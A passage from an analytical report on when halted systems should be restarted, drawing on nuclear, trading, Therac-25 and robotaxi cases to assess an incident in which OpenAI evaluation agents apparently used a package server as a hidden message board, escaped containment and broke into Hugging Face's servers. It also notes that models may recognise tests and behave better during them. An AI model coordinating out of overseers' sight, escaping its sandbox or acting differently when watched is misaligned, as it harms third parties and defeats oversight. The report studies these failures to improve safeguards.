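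The three standards do not require the person at the machine to find out why it stopped, or a manager to get involved after repeated stops, even five in an hour. Operators of large process plants, such as refineries, need to do more. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 13* calls for them to have defined criteria for checking that hardware, control systems and software are ready, both after a full plant trip and when equipment is new or modified.

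### Kill switches in trading

A kill switch cancels a trading firm's open orders and blocks new ones, which gives staff time to find the cause of a fault before they try to repair it. The US broker Knight Capital tried to repair its trading system while it was still running. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after technicians had failed to install new software on one of its eight order-routing servers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that staff then removed the new software from the other seven, which made the problem worse because those servers began to send faulty orders too.

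The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to US markets to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule does not mention a kill switch or specify how to lift a block once the controls have stopped a broker's trading, so the broker decides how to do that.

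The European Union's RTS 6, a set of technical rules for algorithmic trading firms, is more explicit. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and their compliance staff must always be able to do this themselves or contact someone who can. Firms must also count how many times a strategy has executed. After a preset number, the trading system shuts off automatically and stays off until a designated staff member re-enables it. OpenAI's published rules for its research jobs do not combine a fully automatic halt with a restart by an identified person.

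RTS 6 also allows a firm to send an order its controls have blocked, but only for that trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk-management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader cannot approve it alone.

Nasdaq's options market involves someone outside the trading firm in a restart. Under its kill-switch rule, a firm can remove its orders with an electronic message, but it cannot enter new ones under the affected identifier until it has made a spoken request and exchange staff have re-enabled it. The clearing firm, which stands behind the trades, can ask to be notified when this happens, but the exchange does not need its agreement. The spoken request makes restarting slower and more deliberate than stopping. However, the rule does not require the exchange to investigate what went wrong, and a bad restart could harm the clearing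 firm without it having a say, as happened to Hugging Face when OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July.

### How the three systems compare

| Halted system | Who lets it run again | What they check | What moves the decision higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor after an ordinary trip, under Salem's 1983 procedure | The Operations Manager | That the cause is clear and all equipment worked as designed | Doubt on either point sends it to a committee and the General Manager |
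| Reactor that exceeded a safety limit | The NRC | The cause, and the basis for the repair | It is already with the regulator |
| Machine stopped by a guard or an emergency stop | Whoever operates the reset | That the danger zone is clear and the safeguards work | Nothing in the three standards |
| Trading system that shut off after too many executions, under RTS 6 | A designated member of staff | Left to the firm | Nothing specific to this halt |
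| A firm's orders after a Nasdaq options kill switch | The firm asks and exchange staff re-enable | No technical check in the rule | Nothing, because the exchange takes part every time |

Only the nuclear system clearly requires more senior approval to restart after a more severe event. A factory press can usually hurt only the people near it, so someone who can see them all is well placed to decide whether to restart it, whatever caused the stop. Trading losses can spread further, but markets have other protections, including timed trading halts that apply to everyone.

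### Where an AI model differs from a breaker

Salem's engineers could remove the faulty part and measure it. A laboratory tested six of the plant's breakers and found that five needed 28 to 30 ounces of force to trip. The sixth needed 38, and Westinghouse rejected any breaker that needed more than 31. Salem's operator therefore had to show before start-up that each breaker tripped at 31 ounces or less. AI engineers have no equivalent measure of a model's tendency to look for ways out of its environment. They can count how often it tries in a set of tests, but the result depends on which tests they chose.

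A model in training may also have learned its fault, possibly from the episodes that led to the halt, which a worn mechanical part cannot do. Salem could replace its worn attachment with a new one of the same design, and the reasons for trusting the new one were fairly simple. The nearest equivalents for a model are an earlier saved copy, which may already have the fault, and a new training run, which can produce the same fault again if the training tasks still reward it.

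Tests of a model are less reliable evidence for the same reason. Unlike a breaker, a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it, or search for a way round the repair. Thirty-five clean trials of a model would therefore be weaker evidence than Salem's 35 clean trips, unless the engineers also had good reason to think that the model could not tell the trials from real work.

A stopped AI system may not be in a safe state. Engineers know that a tripped reactor mainly needs continued cooling, and a stopped press is usually safe to approach once its moving parts are still. Trading is a closer comparison, because a kill switch cancels a firm's open orders but leaves it with positions that can keep losing money. An AI agent may similarly leave behind a running program, a half-changed database or a message that another agent will act on.

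The number of shutdowns also differs. A reactor trips rarely enough for two senior people to reconstruct each event. If an AI company had 2,000 halts a month and two reviewers spent two hours each on every one, the reviews would take 8,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 50 people. The company would have to use the nuclear procedure for only a small share of its halts and something like the machine operator's reset for the rest.

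To sort halts that way, an AI company would need to define a safety limit in advance. If an agent tried a forbidden connection and a working block stopped it, the halt would count as an ordinary trip. If the agent reached the live internet or another company's systems, it would have exceeded the limit, and the company could not restart it on its own authority. Nuclear engineers derive their limits from a detailed analysis of the plant, and an AI company's first attempt would be much cruder. Even a crude limit would spare staff from having to decide during an incident, while a costly run sat idle, whether the event was serious enough to require outside approval.

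## Why are systems restarted too soon, and what follows?

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July 2026, less than three days after the agents overloaded their package server, Artifactory, and took it offline. Within a week, agents from those evaluations were inside Hugging Face's systems. No safety monitor had tripped, but the people who restored the server also had to decide whether to let the agents continue.

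### What OpenAI knew on 7 July

A monitoring tool had raised an alert about these agents on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

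OpenAI's responders saw the June alert, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders had the important facts and still judged that the run could go on, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. The rule OpenAI published in August would have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe, because they had shown that it was real.

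Artifactory failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, and had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Later on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI does not identify who made them in its timeline. Evaluations resumed the following day.

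OpenAI says the leaders of the response had not heard about the message board, although another team had noticed it in late May and the on-call staff had seen it eight days before the incident opened. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not check this account.

OpenAI learned other things only afterwards. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Artifactory also had further weaknesses that nobody had yet discovered, so it would be unfair to blame the leaders for not knowing about them on 7 July.

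The engineers did know that the server had been taken over and that heavy agent activity had brought it down. Their repair closed the known escape routes but left the agents with the same impossible tasks, and so the same reason to look for another. The engineers might have decided differently if the event had not begun as an outage. Restoring service is enough after an outage, but after a containment failure engineers also need to know why the agents tried to get out and what else they have tried.

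Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) and had a new message board that afternoon. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI did not notice until an alert on 19 July, twelve days after the restart.

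According to OpenAI, the monitors it had in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be a little generous, since the company used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors for the review. But even one day's warning would have left time to stop the evaluations again. The company's two accounts differ slightly on how far it was at fault. In its blog post, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it writes "could have".

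### One key to continue

In some radiotherapy clinics of the 1980s, operators could restart a halted Therac-25 in about a second. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays, and its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the patients died as a result.

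When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required the operator to reset the whole machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P", for "proceed", and continue with the same settings. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

Pauses were routine. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, cites a therapist at one clinic who reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. She had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

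On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. According to Leveson and Turner, the machine started, then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. Its monitor indicated that the patient had received far less than the prescribed dose, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

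His prescription for that day was 180 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation). A typical single treatment was about 200 rads. Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment. The table shows what is known about all six overdoses.

| Overdose | Estimated dose in rads | Did the operator press "P"? |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000 | Not known |
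| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Yes, four times |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure, but probably much less than in 1987 | Not known |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Yes, once |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Over 4,000 in the hospital's test of the fault, 25,000 in AECL's | No press reported |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Yes, once |

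Pressing "P" could multiply the harm, although it did not cause the fault in any of these cases. At Yakima in 1987 the patient should have received 86 rads in total. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that each beam activation delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the restart probably doubled the overdose. At Hamilton the display read "no dose" after every attempt, which made restarting look like the safe choice, and the operator reasonably concluded that the patient still needed the treatment.

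### A slow restart can also be too soon

Staff at Tyler took time to investigate the March accident before putting the machine back into service. They shut it down the next day, and two AECL engineers spent a day testing it but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. An independent engineering firm ruled out an electric shock, and the hospital's physicist checked the calibration. The centre put the machine back into use on 7 April, more than two weeks after the accident. On 11 April, the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

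The machine had passed its tests, but nobody had explained the accident. The physicist, Fritz Hager, found the explanation after the second overdose with the help of the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription very quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it. The engineers had presumably typed more slowly in their tests.

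The people who needed information had also not received it, as at OpenAI. Hager said he asked AECL after the March accident whether it knew of other overdoses, and its staff told him there were none. AECL knew about Hamilton, where it had investigated an apparent overdose the previous summer. If the staff at Tyler had known this too, they would have had much less reason to suspect an electrical problem in their own building.

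AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault either, but suspected a small switch that reported the position of a turntable. It modified the switch and software and told hospitals that the changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though its final report admitted that it could not be sure of the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital's physicist relied on that figure and did not believe the machine could have overdosed her. An exaggerated claim about a repair can do harm well after the restart, because people use it to explain away the next warning.

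### A car that started moving again by itself

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again without human approval, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching more than 7 miles an hour.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a minor side impact to avoid blocking traffic. It would have stayed where it was if the software had recognised a frontal collision with a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on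 without finding out what had happened.

Pulling over is usually sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. But the software decided whether to move based on its own assessment of the crash, with no independent check. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month to change how they behaved after a collision. An AI agent that diagnoses its own halt and then resumes would have the same weakness, and the error that led to the halt may also distort the diagnosis.

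Human approval would not be enough if the operator saw only the software's assessment. A remote operator who received the message "minor side impact, request to pull over" might well have approved the request, much as the operator at Tyler accepted the reading on her screen. To judge the request properly, the remote operator would have needed a camera view of the area under and around the car.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

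Psychologists have tested whether frequent false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or hardly any.

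This matching is a poor strategy. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone responds to a quarter of all alarms without knowing which are true, they miss three-quarters of the real faults. They are also right less often (about 63% of the time) than someone who ignores every alarm (75%), though ignoring every alarm means missing every real fault. In the earlier example, where 9% of halted sessions contained a violation, a reviewer who matched would look carefully at about one session in eleven and let through more than 90% of the violations.

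Experts at work may do better than students in a laboratory, who know that nobody will be hurt. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 warnings to working controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Although 45% of the warnings were false, the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings were more likely to ignore true ones or slower to react to them. The controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the warning came.

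The results probably differ because the controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and used the warning to check their own judgement, while Bliss's students had little to go on except the alarm's record. The operator at Tyler was in the students' position, as a person deciding whether to resume an overnight agent session often will be. If so, showing the reviewer what the agent did could help as much as making the monitor more accurate.

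Accuracy still matters. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled 20 studies of people using warning systems that made mistakes. When the system was right less than about 70% of the time, people generally did worse than with no system. The 70% figure can't be compared directly with the 9% above, because it also counts the times when the system correctly stays silent.

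None of these experiments put people in charge of an AI agent. The OpenAI alert of 27 June is closer, and it doesn't fit the usual explanation about false alarms very well. The responders investigated the alert and found its cause. They seem to have gone wrong afterwards, in judging how much the agents' unexpected behaviour mattered. If people get used to minor misbehaviour by agents, reducing false positives will not correct that, because each of those alerts is true.

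### Running late and nearly finished

Being in a hurry changes how people respond to a warning, even a clear one. *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment in which 40 trainee priests and ministers, on their way to give a talk in another building, passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who believed they were late. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but the experimenters assigned the hurry at random, so differences in character are an unlikely explanation.

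Pilots provide evidence from real work. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared weather radar data with the flight tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. Pilots flew through storms in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters with them. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, close behind another aircraft, or more than 15 minutes late.

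Aviation psychologists call this pull towards finishing the original plan "plan continuation". It is strongest near the goal, when turning back would waste the most effort. The Dallas figures can't prove what the pilots were thinking, and some may have had good reasons to continue. A pilot following another aircraft, for example, has just seen it get through, though this is weak evidence that the next one will, because the storm changes from minute to minute. Similarly, a healthy first restart is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if it keeps trying new routes.

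A restart decision tends to come at such a moment, when engineers have found and repaired a fault, brought the system back, and only have to switch it on. In July, OpenAI's responders had rebuilt a server overnight so that work could continue. The company has not said whether a deadline influenced the decision, so time pressure is only a possible explanation. The plan to continue might have been enough to explain it. Anyone who wanted another week to study the agents' motives would have had to ask for it after the repair appeared to be complete.

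The decision to restart a training run that is 95% finished should weigh the value of finishing against the chance that the fault comes back and the harm it would do. The computing already used can't be recovered either way, but the owner may restart too soon because little work remains and stopping seems wasteful.

### Which remedies the evidence supports

Writing the restart criteria before an incident is a good defence against hurry and plan continuation, because the people writing them are not yet tired or close to finishing a task. The support for this comes from seeing what went wrong in these cases, none of which tested having criteria against having none. The wording of the criteria also matters. At Tyler, a rule that the machine must pass its tests would have allowed the restart on 7 April, while a rule that someone must explain or reproduce the accident would have kept the machine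 off.

Such a strict rule will sometimes keep a healthy system idle, because some faults never come back. A company could allow a restart without an explanation if it assumes the worst about the cause and adds protection that would work even then. For the Therac-25, that would have meant hardware that cut off the beam independently of the software. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had such hardware and shared the software error behind the Tyler accidents. On the Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, the error blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week when new students were using the machine, but it never injured a patient.

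The case for a reviewer from outside the project is more mixed. Tyler had outside help from the manufacturer, AECL, and an independent firm, but neither found the fault. The firm was examining only a narrow question about electric shock, and AECL did not share what it knew. A reviewer with a list of accidents at other hospitals would have been more useful, just as OpenAI's leaders needed to hear from the team that had seen the message board. Independence alone would have achieved little in either case, so whoever reviews a restart should have to ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar.

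AECL's experience casts doubt on limiting repeated resets as a safeguard. After the Hamilton overdose, Canada's radiation regulator told the company to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press "P" to continue. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. That might have spared the Hamilton patient some of the five exposures, but it could not have helped the patients at Tyler in March 1986 or Yakima in 1987, because the operators there pressed the key only once.

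The US Food and Drug Administration later insisted on a full suspension after faults in the dose system, and AECL agreed in December 1986. Less than a month later, the last overdose happened at Yakima, where the company had not yet installed the changes. AECL's own quality manager said the changes would have prevented the overdose. Systems should therefore probably allow no quick resets after faults that may mean serious harm. A limit of two or three is still useful for minor faults, where a repeat suggests that the first diagnosis was wrong.

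The clinic that had 40 dose-rate faults on some days would have struggled to follow the regulator's stricter rule. If a full reset and check took ten minutes, 40 of them would take more than six and a half hours, and staff would soon have looked for a way around the rule. A company that wants people to take each halt seriously also has to reduce the number of needless ones. Engineers can do this by fixing whatever triggers them. Raising the alarm's threshold is quicker, but it also hides some real faults, and an operator who sees fewer alarms may rely too much on the absence of an alarm.

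Of the four remedies, reducing false alarms has the best experimental support, and a ban on quick restarts after serious faults has the clearest support from an actual case. Criteria fixed in advance would probably do the most to prevent a hasty management decision like the one in July, if they required a cause to be identified. A reset limit would not have helped in July, since OpenAI restarted only once.

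### Do disasters exaggerate the danger?

Quick restarts that go well are rarely reported. Therac-25 operators must have pressed "P" many thousands of times without hurting anyone, and engineers routinely restart crashed programs. Someone who reads only about Tyler and Hugging Face will therefore overestimate how often a hasty restart ends badly.

As a rough estimate, suppose that operators pressed "P" 20 times a day on each of the eleven machines, 250 days a year, for the 20 months in which the overdoses occurred. That would be about 92,000 presses, though the true number is unknown. Operators are known to have pressed it in three of the overdoses, or about one overdose for every 30,000 presses. If a ten-minute check before each press would have prevented all three, the checks would have taken about 5,000 hours of machine time for each patient protected. A hospital might do better to spend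 those hours repairing the machine and treating more people.

The objection is right about frequency, which is a reason not to review every halt at length, but it doesn't show that the unrecorded restarts were safe. A restart that goes well often means only that the conditions for the fault did not recur. The Therac-20's blown fuses were harmless and looked like a nuisance for years, but they were signs of an error that killed patients on another machine. At Hamilton, staff treated six more patients without incident on the day of the overdose. At Salem, a nuclear plant restarted safely after its automatic shutdown had failed, but the shutdown failed again three days later.

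Harmful restarts also go unrecorded. AECL denied for months that its machine could have burned the patient in Marietta, and regulators apparently did not hear about the case until after the Tyler accidents. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only because Hugging Face had noticed an attack and some of the stolen credentials matched. If the agents had broken into a company that did not notice, the July restart might still look like a success.

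The size of the possible harm matters as well as its frequency. One bad restart in 30,000 is tolerable if the worst result is a lost hour of work, but not if it is a death, unless the checks would cause more deaths than they prevented. The harm AI agents could do spans that range, from a chatbot session that edits a spreadsheet to a swarm with internet access.

AI companies could answer much of this question with records they already keep. Their systems log every shutdown and restart, so they could count the restarts, measure how long each review took, and check a month later whether the same fault had returned. Therac-25 operators had no such count. Until companies publish theirs, outsiders can study only the restarts that went wrong.

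## What does it cost to keep a system stopped?

A company that reviews a restart carefully has to keep the system stopped during the review. The developer pays for idle machines and releases its products later. Customers lose a service they rely on, and safety researchers can lose access to the models they study. Bystanders can suffer too, for instance when a stopped self-driving car blocks an ambulance.

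### Idle machines and late products

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. Outside experts have estimated the computing cost of one part of the work, the investigation of the July attack. At a security conference that month, OpenAI staff said they had spent 3 million GPU hours on the investigation, using AI agents to search more than 7 billion logs. (A GPU is the usual kind of accelerator, the chip companies use to train and run AI models.) Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that three infrastructure experts valued this computing at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million a safe guess.

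OpenAI spent that money more on investigating the incident than on keeping its systems stopped. It needed to know what its agents had done, so it would have investigated even if it had restarted everything the next morning. As Forlini points out, the company may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case it spent nothing extra but did less research.

Suppose a halt leaves 100,000 accelerators idle, and each costs $2 an hour. The company would lose $200,000 an hour, or $4.8 million a day. Over 11 days, the length of OpenAI's pause in September, it would lose $52.8 million. OpenAI has not said how many accelerators that pause affected.

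The price of $2 an hour is an assumption, but the experts' estimate gives a rough check on it. Dividing their figures by 3 million hours gives $1.33 to $5 an hour, with a middle guess of about $2.33. At the lowest and highest of these prices, the 11 days would cost about $35 million and $132 million.

The true loss would probably be smaller, because a company can give the idle accelerators other work. Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and its customer products during the August pause. If 60% of the idle accelerators moved to work worth 80% as much as the halted run, the 11-day loss would fall from $52.8 million to about $27.5 million. When a pause covers more of a company's work, fewer jobs remain for the idle accelerators, so the loss per accelerator rises.

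Late products could cost more than idle machines. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a day until its successor replaced it. If the model came out 11 days late and the successor came out on time, the company would lose $220 million, about four times the cost of the idle machines. If the successor were also 11 days late, the company would mostly receive the same income later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected later releases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

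Monitoring is a separate cost, because OpenAI pays for it whether or not anything halts. The overhead is roughly 20% of the monitored computing, and the company has said it will not pass this on to customers. It did not say how much of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web notes, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into dollars. In the invented example, if half of the $4.8 million a day went on monitored output, monitoring would cost $480,000 a day and would match the cost of the 11-day halt after 110 days. A company that halts only a few times a year could therefore spend more on monitoring than on halts.

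### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, together with the other data engineers need to resume from that point. Engineers save checkpoints at intervals because machines fail often in large runs, but they also limit how much training is lost in a safety halt. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators have been training a model for 20 days, with a checkpoint every four hours, when a monitor stops the run. The table shows how much training the company would have to repeat and what that would cost at the same $2 an hour.

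| How the engineers continue | Training lost | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from the latest checkpoint | Up to 4 hours | Up to $800,000 |
| Go back to a checkpoint from day 12 | 8 days | $38.4 million |
| Begin a fresh run | 20 days | $96 million |

These amounts are in addition to the cost of the idle time. If engineers resume from the latest checkpoint, the wait costs far more than the lost training, so a faster review would save the most money. If they start a new run, the lost training costs more than an 11-day wait, so an earlier alert would save more than a faster review. If the monitor had stopped the run on day 2, starting over would have lost only $9.6 million.

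A checkpoint saves the model but not necessarily the environment it was working in. If an agent is six hours into a task when training is halted, its half-written files and open connections may be gone by the time training resumes, in which case the engineers have to discard that attempt. These losses grow as companies train models on longer tasks.

An owner who stands to lose $96 million on a run has a strong reason to argue for restarting from the latest checkpoint, even if the model may have learned something bad before the halt. OpenAI accepted the larger loss in September when it decided not to put the escaped model back into training. It has not published the cost of that decision.

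### Customers and safety researchers

When a company halts training, its customers keep the products they have and wait longer for the next one. They notice a halt in a working service at once, as users of Fable 5 did during its 18-day suspension in June. The effect on customers also depends on when the system stops. An agent that stops overnight while sorting old invoices may cause no problems, but if one stops halfway through a payroll run, staff have to work out by hand who has been paid.

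A broad halt can also stop the work that would make a restart safe. Researchers who study how a model misbehaves have to run the model, often with the same tools that made it dangerous. Moving safety work to secure environments first, as OpenAI did in the summer, shortens the delay to this research. The problem may still grow, because OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Halting its strongest models would then also remove its strongest defences.

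A shutdown could exempt safety work, but that work can itself be dangerous. The July attack came from an evaluation of hacking ability, which is a safety test. An exempted job would need its own tight containment, and someone would have to decide that its results were worth the risk.

Stopping can also help a company keep its safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Nobody can measure how many resignations the pause prevented, but replacing an experienced team could easily take longer than two weeks.

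### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Most AI training can stop without getting in anybody's way, but a driverless car that stops in the street blocks traffic. In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car would stop automatically, request confirmation from a remote worker that it could proceed, and wait for the answer.

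The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator the next month. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

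Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in local accounts seems to count stops, not cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since the regulator's measure also includes stops in heavy traffic. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so the total delay is unknown.

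*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how Waymo cars obstructed emergency services. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, with one transit vehicle delayed by 41 minutes.

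The two accounts differ somewhat. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, while the city recorded at least four. The city also lists a car that blocked firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, during the hours that Waymo describes as untroubled. Waymo was writing only about how its cars handled dark signals, so both statements may be true, but its description leaves out much of what the city recorded. The city admits that its staff recorded incidents only when they had time, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

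Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Reports to the city about stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The cars still had to park or reach a depot, presumably by driving through the same dark intersections and requesting the same confirmations. In The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. An earlier halt would have left more time to bring the cars in before the requests accumulated.

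### When approvals run short

Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many of them at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. That ratio can work well on an ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times and places, but in a blackout hundreds of them send remote operators the same query within minutes.

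A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose 20 operators answer requests from cars, each handling one a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but if 22 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the last will wait five and a half minutes. The real numbers would differ, and the queue would grow more slowly than this because waiting cars send no new requests.

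Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its systems can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often, and the company gets an internal alert when requests surge. Removing some human checks adds risk. In 2023, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian after moving off without human approval. For a car at a dark signal, though, the chance of a bad crossing was small, while the chance of blocking an ambulance by waiting rose with every car in the queue.

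AI companies could run into the same shortage. A faulty update to a monitor might halt 500 jobs in an hour, and an outage of OpenAI's Control Room would stop even more. If each job needs a 30-minute review, five reviewers on duty can clear ten an hour, and the last job will wait more than two days. The reviewers could save most of that time by recognising the common cause and deciding on the whole group together. They would still have to check the 500 for any real violation, since a genuine alert could easily be missed among the false ones.

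They also need to sort the queue by who is waiting. In December, emergency dispatchers waited on hold like ordinary callers. In June 2025 they had already made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. A California law passed in 2024 requires driverless-car companies, from July 2026, to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. A similar line to an AI company would help a hospital whose system has stopped, or a firm whose agent was halted partway through changing its servers.

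### More stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. GDN Online reported that passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) reported that one man was stuck on an elevated ring road and that videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped ones from behind.

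By late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, so it is unclear whether a safety mechanism stopped the cars or they broke down. Either way, a stopped car was a hazard to drivers coming up behind it at speed.

Waymo was involved in two later incidents in San Francisco. In one, on 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Waiting made the restart harder, because a car with a flat battery can't drive away even after someone gives it permission, and tow trucks had to remove some of the cars.

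Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that heavy rain in November flooded some of the city's streets and Waymo cars blocked intersections, so the company suspended service until the weather improved. Continuing to drive could have been worse. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Once a car meets deep water, it has no good option left in the lane, so it is more useful for the company to decide earlier, while it can still keep the car off that street.

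Engineers can design a system to have a safe place to stop as well as a way to stop. For a car, that means a kerb outside the flow of traffic. A software agent could finish or undo the database change it has begun before it halts, unless that change set off the alert. In that case, the monitor has to cut the agent off at once, and people have to repair what it leaves behind.

### Does a pause hand the lead to a rival?

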